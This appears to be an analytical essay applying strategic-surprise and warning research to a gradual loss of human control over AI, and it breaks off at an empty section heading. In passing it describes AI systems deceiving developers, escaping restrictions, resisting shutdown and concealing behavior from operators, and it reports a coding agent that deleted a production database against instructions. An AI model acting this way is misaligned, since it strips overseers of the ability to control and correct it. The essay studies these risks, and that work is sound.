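# Lessons from Strategic Surprise for Noticing a Gradual Loss of Control over AI

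## What strategic surprise is and how warning works

The study of strategic surprise asks why governments and other well-informed institutions fail to foresee events they already have evidence of. It began with the Japanese attack on the US fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. That autumn, US Army and Navy codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and in November Washington sent three general war warnings to its commanders in Hawaii and the Philippines. According to NSA's *Pearl Harbor* (2021), a short history from the US signals intelligence agency, none of the Army's codebreakers was surprised that Japan attacked, but all of them were surprised by the location.

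In 1945 and 1946, a joint committee of Congress asked how the attack on Pearl Harbor could happen to a country with "some of the finest intelligence available in our history" (quoted in HistoryNet). Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, gave the lasting answer. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) reconstructed the intelligence as officials saw it before the attack and concluded that nobody at the center had put the scattered pieces together. The Pentagon at first classified the manuscript. After it was published, according to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), analysts applied its argument to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Donald Rumsfeld reportedly made his staff read it when he was defense secretary.

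### What makes a surprise strategic

A strategic surprise is a development that overturns the assumptions behind decision makers' plans and forces a major response. The term used to refer more narrowly to an unexpected act by a rival, usually an attack. In *Ascertaining a Strategic Surprise*, a memo for the Atlantic Council think tank, Inboden (2017) also included pandemics, popular revolutions and upheavals in allied countries. Inboden noted that such surprises are often not evident when they first occur, so a government can be in the middle of one without knowing it.

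In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) distinguish strategic surprises from ordinary ones by who caused them, whom they surprised, how much they disrupted and what response they called for. The surprised party has to be a decision maker responsible for policy on the matter. An event can still qualify if some expert saw it coming, or even if the decision maker had a warning and set it aside. They concede that the label is somewhat discretionary, because policymakers decide what warrants a major change of course. This is a problem for slow dangers, because if leaders never respond, a strict reader could conclude that nothing strategic had happened. The sensible reading is that the situation has to demand a major response, whether or not anyone delivers one.

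Their main addition is technology. A strategic technological surprise, in their framework, is a technological development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, changes a strategic domain and so requires a major response. It can come at any point in a technology's life, and they distinguish six ways:

- A discovery may be revolutionary in itself, as penicillin was.
- It may arrive early. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years ahead of US intelligence estimates.
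- People may find a new use for a familiar device, as soldiers in Ukraine did with hobby drones.
- A technology may spread faster than norms can follow. Facebook went from a network for college students to a global source of news in about a decade.
- Side effects may surface much later and somewhere else, as cancer did with asbestos.
- Several technologies may combine, as the internet did with personal computers and smartphones.

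Unlike the Soviet bomb test, which a government carried out on a particular date, asbestos disease had no single date and no one behind it. Langan Riekhof and Lin accept that this sort of disruption can happen without anyone intending it. *Kinetic Predictive Analytic Technique* (2022), an article in a CIA journal, uses the term "strategic surprise" more narrowly, linking it to discontinuous change, in which present conditions shift abruptly. That definition excludes slow cases. The Hoover framework is a sorting scheme that its authors call provisional and do not test, but it seems the better guide on this point. A surprise overturns an assumption, and an assumption can go on failing for years before anyone checks it, so people can discover a slow change suddenly.

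### Strategic and tactical warning

A warning is a judgment that a danger is growing, delivered to someone able to act on it. The wording follows *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), which began in the early 1970s as a classified textbook by Cynthia Grabo, a US government analyst who specialized in warning for some thirty years. Grabo argues that no spy or satellite can collect a warning directly. Someone has to infer it from incomplete evidence, and nobody can confirm the inference until it is too late for the warning to help.

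Practitioners recognize two kinds of warning, tactical and strategic. In Davis (2003), a paper by the veteran CIA analyst Jack Davis, tactical warning concerns the time, place and method of a particular attack. Strategic warning concerns a rise in the level of danger, or a change in its character, and comes early enough for general preparation. *Warning Intelligence*, a 1987 monograph by Grabo, distinguishes the two by the time remaining: warning is tactical when the attacking forces are already moving or nobody can call them back, and strategic while countermeasures are still possible. The two definitions agree in most military cases.

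*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes both strategic and tactical warning before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. American and British intelligence services gave strategic warning when they told their governments three months ahead that an attack was coming. Large troop movements toward the border followed, which Copple classes as operational warning, an intermediate category. Tactical warning came on 19 February, days before the first bombardment, when the Russians were setting up field hospitals near the border.

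Davis thinks governments overrate tactical warning. Attackers learn from past attempts just as defenders do, so some attacks will always come without notice. Warning should therefore aim to limit damage, whether or not anyone predicts the event. A homeowner cannot know which night a burglar will come, but can still install lights, better locks and an alarm. The homeowner has to pay for them without being sure of a break-in, may be mocked by the neighbors, and also needs money for flood and fire insurance. When a danger does not lead to a single event, the only warning anyone can give is the kind that prompts such precautions.

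### From evidence to action

Evidence has to pass through five stages before a warning is useful: collection, interpretation, communication, decision and action. Copple describes a four-step version by the strategist Thomas Mahnken, in which a state's intelligence service must collect the evidence, analysts must interpret it correctly, decision makers must choose to act, and those who act must pick the right measure. Grabo would add communication between analysts and decision makers as a separate stage, since an analyst's conclusion doesn't help if it isn't passed on.

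Collectors need to know what to look for. In the late 1940s, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, small groups of US analysts began listing the things a state might do before going to war. Each item is an indicator, something that observers decide in advance to watch for because it would suggest that a danger is growing. An indication is evidence that the indicator has appeared. Suppose a householder suspects a leak inside a wall and decides to check whether the water meter moves at night with every tap off. Movement of the meter is the indicator, and if the meter moves on Tuesday night, that is an indication. It proves little by itself, because a toilet tank may have been refilling, but the householder would not have had this evidence without deciding beforehand to check the meter.

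Grabo defines an indicator more narrowly, as a step that an adversary may take in preparing for hostilities. The idea still applies to the leak, which has no adversary, but indicators are harder to identify in such cases. An army must move fuel, ammunition and hospitals before it fights, and it usually has a written doctrine, so an analyst can work out much of the list of indicators from what an attack requires. When nobody is planning the harm, the analyst has to derive the list from a theory of how the harm develops, and if the theory is wrong, the list will be wrong too.

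Grabo illustrates the whole sequence with China's entry into the Korean War in autumn 1950. Intelligence collection went well. On 3 October, Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that their forces would enter Korea if US and UN troops crossed the 38th parallel. American forces first detected Chinese troops in Korea around 26 October, and later took prisoners and identified units.

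Interpretation was slower. Analysts accepted that a substantial Chinese build-up was under way but underestimated the size of the force. Grabo argues that good interpretation depends less on the newest reports than on reviewing everything from the preceding weeks and months. Preparations for war start early, and the last days before an attack often bring fewer new signs, so an analyst who follows only each day's reports may think the danger is easing. In this case, an interagency committee reached a judgment on 15 November that Grabo considers a substantial warning, though it could have been clearer and more forceful.

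Nobody can now say who read the judgment or how many readers believed it. Grabo argues that circulating a document is not enough, because the official "must know that he has been warned", and a busy official who reads only the first paragraph will miss an ominous phrase deep in a long text. President Truman and General MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, had met on Wake Island in mid-October, both believing that China would probably stay out of the war. Nobody ordered the forces to halt their advance toward the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, or to prepare defenses in case China intervened. The Chinese offensive began on 26 November. Grabo concludes that the quality of the intelligence made no difference because it did not lead to action.

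### Grading a warning

Historians usually classify Korea as an intelligence failure, even though the collectors and, eventually, the analysts did fairly well. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) objects to sorting every case into success or failure and proposes grading each warning on three dimensions. The analytical dimension is how accurate and timely the understanding of the threat was. The process dimension is whether the warning passed through the organization to the people who could use it. The political dimension is how receptive those people were. Each dimension gets one of five grades: full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure or complete failure.

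Full success does not mean that the bad event never happened. Decision makers have to get the warning while it is still useful, take it seriously, understand what outcome it describes and recognize that considering a response is their job. They may even dismiss it, provided they do so on the merits. Ikani applied the scheme to three cases:

| Case | Analysis | Process | Political reception |
|---|---|---|---|
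| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| EU warning before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

The American case shows how far apart the grades can be. In 2014 Dutch intelligence penetrated the network of Cozy Bear, a hacking group tied to the Russian intelligence services, and in 2015 it told the Americans. An FBI agent then called the Democratic National Committee, whose computers the group had entered. The switchboard put him through to the general help desk. An employee who took a later call doubted that the caller was from the FBI and wrote a memo that alarmed nobody. Full cooperation came only in June 2016, and the following month WikiLeaks published 20,000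 of the committee's emails.

Before Crimea, by contrast, the warning got through. The EU's consulate in Sevastopol reported Russian troop movements, and the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers raised the danger with their EU counterparts, who discounted both as hawks on Russia. The two cases needed different fixes, which calling them both "failures" would obscure. The Americans needed a better way to reach the people under attack, but a faster channel would have changed little for the Europeans, whose ministers needed to listen to colleagues they were inclined to dismiss.

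Judging warnings by results can also mislead because a warning that prompts good precautions may remove the danger and then look like a false alarm. The same warning can also succeed with one government and fail with another. In early 2022, the US government accepted that Russia might well invade Ukraine, which Ikani counts as a success even though the invasion went ahead. The French and German governments did not believe the warning, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began.

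Ikani's grades are still one scholar's judgments, and others could grade differently. They rest on 23 public records about three cases, chosen partly because they were well documented and showed a spread. Davis reads the public record on the attacks of 11 September 2001 as showing that officials received strategic warning and believed it, yet did not take protective measures to match. Ikani writes that the warnings about al-Qaida did not resonate with leaders who had built their security policy around missile defense. The two disagree about how political leaders received the warnings, and perhaps about nothing else, which is a narrower dispute than whether "intelligence failed".

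### Why the literature matters for AI

This work appeals to people worried about AI because their problem, as in 1941, seems to be more about interpreting information than getting it. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that academic papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early notice of new technologies, but that it is hard to work out which developments matter. Their example is DeepSeek, whose R1 model shocked US policymakers in 2025 but not most AI researchers, since the signs of Chinese progress were public. Officials seldom talked to those researchers, and outside observers had assumed that a country cut off from the best chips could not compete. A gradual loss of control, meaning a slow decline across many institutions in people's ability to steer or reverse what AI systems do, might never produce an event that draws attention as R1's release did.

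It is unclear whether explanations drawn mostly from attacks fit a gradual loss of control over AI. Langan Riekhof and Lin call deception the easiest route to surprise, and deception requires someone with a plan to hide. Scholars have also mostly studied single failures, because successes tend to stay secret or pass unnoticed, so a condition found in every failure may have been just as common where warning worked. With that reservation, research on surprise and on accidents points to five causes that can operate without a deceiver: ambiguous signals; fixed expectations that lead people to explain warnings away; information lost within and between organizations; the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a safety standard because no disaster has followed; and warnings that decision makers hear but do not act on.

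## Gradual loss of control over AI, and how it differs from an attack

Most accounts of how people might lose control of AI describe a takeover in which a capable system deceives its developers, escapes their restrictions and seizes power quickly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower route on which no AI system has to plan anything. Companies, governments and individuals each hand work to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, and together these choices leave people with little influence over the institutions they live under. The argument is theoretical and rests on economic history, political science and analogy, not experiments.

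### The argument and its critics

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, and partly because economies, states and cultures cannot run without human labor, thought and cooperation. They think the second, implicit kind of reason matters more than the explicit kind and is harder to notice, because nobody has ever lived without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payments for labor have made up around 60% for over a century. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because the buyers earn money from work too. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs guards who could refuse an order. Culture has had a weaker safeguard of the same kind, since an ideology that ruined its community tended to die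 out with it.

The closest thing to a test of the premise that institutions serve people because they need them is the "rentier state", whose government lives on oil or similar income. Such governments depend less on taxpayers and, on Kulveit and colleagues' reading of the research, become more independent of their citizens. Norway has stayed a democracy through decades of large oil revenues, but it was a democracy before it found oil and it still taxes its citizens. Institutions also look after many people who give them nothing in return, such as the very old and the severely ill. Those people have votes and relatives who work, so this doesn't refute the premise, but it does suggest that law and moral conviction have some force of their own. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how much.

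The next step in the argument is that AI can replace people in these roles. Earlier machines automated narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, for example, but a person had to know which sum to do. AI may come to do both. A company that insisted on human review of every decision would then lose business to one that didn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would leave employers short of skilled staff and give them another reason to automate.

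Critics dispute how fast this will happen. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the founding statement of the research organization STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describes AI as a transformative technology like electricity and the internet, not a separate species.

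This mostly affects when control would be lost. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability, and organizations that took thirty years to hand over their decisions could end up where faster ones did. A slow pace does give people more time to correct course, but they have to use it. Kapoor and colleagues would probably agree, since they describe existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and resilience as the most neglected defense against AI risks. The main disagreement is over whether the bottlenecks will last. Some of them are people, such as inspectors, reviewers and licensing officials, whose jobs an organization might also give to AI.

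If AI replaces people, institutions have less reason to serve them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies gains less from a healthy, educated population, and automated police cannot refuse an order on grounds of conscience. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but steadily lose influence. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be harder to warn about because the economy would be growing, crime might be falling and public services might be improving. Owning shares in AI companies might not protect people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

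Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in these scenarios are onlookers. In the past, people have fought back against new technology. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, which represents screenwriters, went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks resistance may be stronger this time because many of the workers whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled and better able to organize. It may also come early, because people may act on what they believe AI will do before it does it, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls a reaction large enough to redirect AI's development a "social singularity".

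Jedlička has found a real gap, since Kulveit and colleagues write little about conflict and expect AI surveillance and policing to hold down unrest. But his examples only partly support his case. He grants that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. And a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, a dependence that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. Protest would therefore be most effective early on, when the evidence of harm was still thin. Jedlička also concedes that a failed uprising can entrench the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out.

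Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture cannot be relied on to keep each other in check, because the links between them carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. For decades, for example, tobacco companies used their money to sway both government policy and public attitudes. Trying to fix a problem in one system can also move it to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now rely on the state for their income, and the state no longer needs their taxes.

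Jedlička complains that this account leaves out feedback that would slow the loss of control and includes only feedback that makes it worse. He adds that countries will diverge. The European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, may absorb job losses better than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. The first complaint is slightly overstated, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss oversight laws, taxes on AI revenue and social norms against excessive autonomy. They treat such limits mostly as stopgaps, because each gives up some of AI's economic value and so rewards whoever evades it, including countries that don't adopt it. Whether the slowing feedback is stronger than the worsening feedback is an empirical question, and neither paper estimates the strength of either.

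The claim that the result may be irreversible has the least support. In the past, regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed because they depended on people, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove that limit. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that evidence of a long disruption is not evidence of a permanent one. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain why no realistic means of recovery would remain. Kulveit and colleagues describe possible obstacles to recovery, such as surveillance and economic dependence, but they say that further research is needed to find where any point of no return lies. People can design warnings without knowing this, because a loss of control that took a generation to undo would be bad enough to justify a warning.

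### What counts as losing control

Official definitions of loss of control fit this scenario poorly. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use and focused on two developed through wide consultation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by many governments, requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues cite a case in which an AI coding system wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. This counts as loss of control under the European definition but not under the International AI Safety Report's, because people easily regained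 control.

Stix and colleagues propose grading events by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. They kept the 12 concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage, and four of those 12 ended in human extinction. They put human disempowerment out of scope because of its "uncertain nature", which was reasonable given their method. But relative disempowerment could happen during an economic boom, with no damage to add up, so a government that relied on such a scale could not grade it.

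A more useful distinction for slow change comes from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adopt it in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which applies an accident-analysis method from engineering to AI. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Gradual disempowerment is mainly passive, but the two can combine, because an organization that has stopped checking its systems would struggle to notice one working against it. Barrett and colleagues also stress that a hazard can arise while every component behaves as intended. Tests of individual AI systems could therefore all find no problems while people continued to lose control.

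The 2026 edition of the safety report classes loss of control as a malfunction and threats to human autonomy as a systemic risk, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development think tank. This division could leave no one responsible for passive loss of control. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes that the experts behind the report differ widely on how likely loss of control is, and that some call it implausible. They were judging whether an AI system might operate beyond anyone's control, so their views don't cover the chance that people will stop exercising control they still formally have.

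*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It gives the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so stays hungry after a great harvest. People ultimately want things like food, shelter and friendship, and power over machines is at most a means to these. They could therefore keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. They could also lose it without any AI system gaining control, because AI had disrupted the things they relied on.

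On this account, control has four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals and change them later.
- They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call requisite variety.
- The parts of the system must pursue goals that fit with those of the whole.

Control also comes in degrees and differs from person to person. A minister may control a policy that leaves claimants with no control over their own cases.

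This definition shifts attention from how AI systems behave to what people can still get done, which seems right for slow change. But it is very broad. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time, so an alarm set to detect any instance of it would go off constantly. The definition could also be applied too narrowly. It includes the ability to set new goals, so a monitor that tracked only whether people were getting what they wanted would miss a case of relative disempowerment in which people get nearly everything they currently want but lose the ability to change the arrangement.

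### When delegation stops being reversible

People often delegate decisions without losing control of them. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish delegation from loss of control by whether people can still challenge decisions, revise the goals and change the arrangement. Keeping control doesn't require people to supervise every action or understand every component.

At an imaginary agency that awards disability benefits, software recommends a decision in each case and an official signs it. In the first year, the officials read the files and overturn some of the recommendations, and they could go back to deciding cases by hand within a few weeks. This is ordinary delegation, even if the officials accept nine out of ten recommendations.

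Ten years later the organization chart is unchanged, and an official still signs every decision because the law requires it. But the experienced caseworkers have retired, and the agency stopped training replacements long ago. Each official signs several hundred decisions a day, which leaves no time to check the hundreds of pieces of data the software draws on.

By Sienicki and Sienicki's test the signature counts for nothing, but the agency may still be able to recover. A claimant might appeal to a tribunal whose staff can decide the case from scratch. The legislature might suspend the software and pay to train new caseworkers. If that would take two years and a great deal of money, the agency has lost control for now, while the country still has a way back. The competing definitions give different verdicts on the agency in this state:

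| Definition | Has the agency lost control? |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Arguably yes, since officials cannot reliably direct decisions they are unable to check |
| International AI Safety Report | No, as long as there is a clear way back, even a costly one |
| Chin and colleagues | Partly: the agency can no longer sense errors, but the legislature can still set the goals |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Not permanently, while appeal or retraining remains realistic |

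The agency could lose its ability to recover control even if nothing further changed inside it. The tribunal might adopt the same software. Colleges might close their courses for caseworkers, and every other agency might need the same few people who remember how to do the job. One agency can borrow staff from its neighbors, but they cannot all do so at once. An auditor who visited the institutions one at a time could therefore find each of them recoverable, so a gradual loss of control has to be judged across many institutions together.

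### How slow change differs from an attack

Pearl Harbor shows how far this is from the cases on which scholars built the study of surprise.

| | Attack on Pearl Harbor | Gradual loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Japan's leaders planned it | No one has to intend it |
| Date | 7 December 1941 | None |
| Secrecy | Japan hid the approach of its fleet | Much of the evidence is public |
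| Location | A naval base in Hawaii | Many institutions in many countries |
| Reversibility | Immediate losses, but the country could still respond | Each step is reversible, but the total may not be |

A gradual loss of control over AI has no date, so nobody who warns of it can be proved right, and it is equally hard to show that the warning was a false alarm. An analyst who predicted the attack on Pearl Harbor would have been proved right the morning it happened, whereas someone who warns of a gradual loss of control may wait decades and never see the matter settled. Tactical warning has no equivalent here because it needs a time and a place.

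Watchers need little secret information to notice a gradual loss of control, because companies announce their use of AI and governments publish contracts for it. But this helps less than it might seem, because each announcement describes a sensible local decision, and the danger comes from the combined effect of many such decisions. The evidence is also spread across institutions. In 1941 the Army and Navy at least knew that defending Hawaii was their job. A labor ministry, a court system and a broadcasting regulator may each see part of a general loss of human influence, but none of them is responsible for putting the parts together.

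Attacks also tend to end complacency. The United States declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor, with its factories, its government and most of its armed forces intact. A gradual loss of control has no single event that alerts people in this way, and they have fewer means of responding the later they start.

Active loss of control differs less from an attack. An AI system that concealed its behavior from its operators would be something like an adversary, so much of what intelligence services know about deception would apply. Research on disasters that develop slowly in plain view offers a better model for passive loss.

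### The creeping crisis

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020), written in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, defines a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that evolves over time and space. Smaller precursor events foreshadow it, attention to it varies, and the authorities do too little about it. The paper builds on a scheme that sorts crises by how fast they begin and end. A creeping crisis begins and ends slowly, unlike the Cuban missile crisis, which did both quickly, and it may be hard to say when a creeping crisis started or whether it is over.

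Their account has two variables, the growth of the threat and the attention it receives, and each can change without the other. AIDS killed large numbers of Americans for years in the 1980s while politicians hardly mentioned it, and the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. In the Netherlands, experts warned for years about the growing violence and wealth of drug gangs. On 18 September 2019 a gunman killed Derk Wiersum, a lawyer for a witness against a gang leader, outside his home in Amsterdam, and the next day politicians said they were shocked. In both cases attention rose sharply after a single death, although the threat was much the same as it had been a week before.

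Attention can also fall while the threat grows. Boin and colleagues observe that when the authorities deal effectively with a symptom, concern often fades even though the cause remains. Resistance to antibiotics builds up over many years, but the public sees it as separate outbreaks in particular hospitals, each of which ends. Similarly, a government might withdraw one faulty AI benefits system after a scandal. Newspapers would report that it had fixed the problem, and other agencies would keep delegating to AI as before.

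Even when a society clearly recognizes a creeping crisis, it may decide to live with it because too many people depend on its cause. Boin and colleagues give cheap antibiotics, carbon-emitting vehicles and big data as examples. AI fits this pattern closely. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the threat from AI grows through dependence on it, which would make it harder to act as the need to act grows.

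A theory of missing attention can apply even to a technology that people discuss constantly, because attention, in Boin and colleagues' terms, varies by audience and by subject. Jedlička points to surveys, protests and open quarrels among leading researchers as signs that society is already reacting to AI. But citizens may worry about their jobs, and regulators about dangerous models, without anyone in office asking whether agencies could still work without their software. Boin and colleagues add that officials tend to overlook what they don't measure.

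The idea of a creeping crisis is a limited guide. Boin and colleagues offer a working definition and a list of research questions, but tested neither. They drew most of their examples from threats that had already become obvious, so the examples don't show how many slow-building worries came to nothing. Because the definition requires an inadequate response, people can apply it with confidence only in hindsight. AI may also be worse than their examples in one respect. Once politicians paid attention to AIDS, doctors, laboratories and health departments were able to act. In a gradual loss of control, some of the officials and journalists who would have to notice the problem may be relying on AI systems for their information.

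## Ambiguous signals

A signal is information that bears on the real danger, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading information around it. A signal is ambiguous when it is nearly as likely to appear without the danger as with it. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book made ambiguity the standard explanation for Pearl Harbor. Some later writers think the Americans had hardly any real signals to misread.

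### What American officials knew in 1941

Wohlstetter thought American officials had plenty of information. The New York Sun's obituary, *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*, quotes her as writing, "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy". Officials expected Japan to attack somewhere, but the evidence was consistent with attacks on Siberia, Alaska, the Panama Canal, the Philippines and Malaya as well as Hawaii. She thought they missed the right messages because of "a plethora of irrelevant ones".

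The items themselves show what she meant. Ford (1991), in *The Primary Purpose of National Estimating*, wrote an imaginary intelligence estimate for 4 December 1941. The document is an invention, but US officers really did know every alarming item in it. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking whose article HistoryNet republished, explains how officials at the time understood some of the same evidence. Most of it had at least one innocent or misleading reading:

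| What officers knew | Reading that fits Hawaii | Other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo asked its Honolulu consulate to report ships by smaller areas of the harbor | Pilots needed to know where to aim | Japanese intelligence was thorough, or wanted shorter messages |
| US radio operators lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers | The carriers had sailed for Hawaii | They were in home waters, as they had been when they fell silent in February and July |
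| On 2 December Tokyo told several embassies and consulates to destroy most of their codes | War with the United States was close | War was close, but might start in Southeast Asia |
| In January the US ambassador passed on a rumor of a planned surprise attack on Pearl Harbor | Someone had leaked a real plan | It was secondhand gossip from the Peruvian minister |
| Unconfirmed reports described Japanese naval aircraft practicing torpedo attacks on ships in harbor | They were rehearsing for Pearl Harbor | They had another port in mind, since the US Navy thought Pearl Harbor too shallow for torpedoes |

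Several of these items were good evidence that war was coming but gave little indication of where it would begin. The Navy Department's message of 27 November, reprinted in *Pearl Harbor Warnings* from OLLI at George Mason University, had the same weakness. It opened with "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning", but told commanders to expect a landing in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo, all thousands of miles from Hawaii.

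Earlier alarms added to the noise. Colonel Rufus Bratton, who ran the Far East section of Army intelligence, used the decoded messages to predict that fighting would start on 30 November. Ford writes that Bratton lost credibility when that day passed quietly, a week before the attack.

### Did the intercepts contain a warning?

Kahn explicitly rejects Wohlstetter's account. "There were no true signals, no clear indications of the attack," he writes. The Americans could read Japan's main diplomatic cipher, usually within hours, but the diplomats who used it, including the ambassadors in Washington, didn't know about the plan. Naval messages were more likely to reveal it, but codebreakers could understand only 10 to 15 percent of each one, and Japan never sent the strike force a radio message that mentioned Pearl Harbor.

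Kahn also argues that the reports on ships in Pearl Harbor were not enough to reveal the plan. Between 1 August and 6 December, the Americans intercepted 59 messages about ship movements in the Philippines and only 20 about Hawaii. An analyst relying on message counts would have predicted an attack on the Philippines. Kahn concludes that the United States needed more intelligence, perhaps from a spy high in the Japanese government or from intercept operators in the American embassy in Tokyo, and he admits that neither would have been easy to arrange.

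The Israeli scholar Ariel Levite reached a similar conclusion in a 1987 book that compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when the US Navy foresaw a Japanese attack and ambushed the attackers. The comparison resembles an experiment because the same navy faced the same enemy six months later. Levite argued that the Navy succeeded the second time because it had collected better information.

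Midway supports this only in part. According to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025), the codebreaking unit at Pearl Harbor could still read only a small portion of the Japanese messages it intercepted. Its analysts saw that something large was coming in the central Pacific, reconstructed the Japanese map grid, and inferred that the target, "AF", was Midway. They tested this inference by having the base at Midway report by radio, in plain language, that it was short of fresh water. The codebreakers soon read a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. Better collection made the inference possible, but the analysts resolved the ambiguity by arranging an event that would produce such a message only if they were right.

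The political scientist Richard Betts answered Levite's book in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989), and Levite published a response the same year. One difficulty with the comparison is that the United States was at peace before Pearl Harbor and at war before Midway. INSS (2024), a paper from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that forces already at war are readier for an attack, which helps explain why some wartime surprises fail. The people also differed, and *Pearl Harbor and Midway (2016)* attributes the two outcomes largely to two individuals. It stresses that before Midway Admiral Chester Nimitz, the fleet's commander, came to trust the intelligence analysis he received. Because the two cases differ in these ways, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from intelligence collection.

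In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl compares a larger set of failures and successes and takes a middle position. He finds that success requires both precise tactical intelligence and leaders willing to listen to it. A review from Air University Press notes that this contradicts the usual belief that Americans had enough intelligence before Pearl Harbor and simply misunderstood or ignored it. Ford thinks the Americans could have obtained some useful intelligence. Codebreakers gave low priority to messages between Tokyo and the Honolulu consulate, and he believes that reading more of them would "definitely" have raised awareness that Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor is, was a possible target. That seems too confident, since by Kahn's count Tokyo asked about other ports even more often.

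Kahn appears to be right about the place of the attack and Wohlstetter about the approach of war. They may also disagree less than his tone implies. INSS (2025) summarizes her as blaming both a lack of concrete warnings and a failure to tell signals from noise. The dispute still matters in practice, because an organization should spend money on collection if it has too little information and on analysis if it has too much.

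### Hindsight and the study of failures

Anyone who reads the 1941 messages today knows which ones mattered. The request to divide up the harbor now looks like preparation for bombing, and it is hard to see it as a clerk in Washington would have, among dozens of similar requests about other ports. For this reason, Kahn dismisses several theories about the attack as hindsight. Memory also fades quickly. Less than three years after the Cuban missile crisis, Wohlstetter (1965) remarked in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* that its atmosphere was already almost as hard to recall as the weeks before Pearl Harbor.

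The choice of cases creates a related problem. Suppose a historian studies twenty surprise attacks and finds neglected warnings in the files before every one. The files from twenty quiet months might hold just as many warnings. To find out whether the warnings meant anything, the historian would also need to study attacks that people foresaw, alarms that came to nothing, and periods with neither an alarm nor an attack. Dahl's method improves on this by including attacks that people foresaw. False alarms are harder to study because few people write books about them.

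INSS repeats a story about two parrots that makes the same point. A red parrot predicts war every day, and a blue parrot predicts peace. The blue parrot is right for thousands of days in a row. When war comes, the red parrot will seem wise to anyone who examines only that day, although neither parrot knew whether war was coming.

There is no completed case of a gradual loss of control over AI to study, either of failure or of success, so researchers can't search the files from before the event. They have only present-day observations that worry some people, and they don't know how often such observations would appear in a society that was adopting AI and keeping control of it.

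### How much a signal is worth

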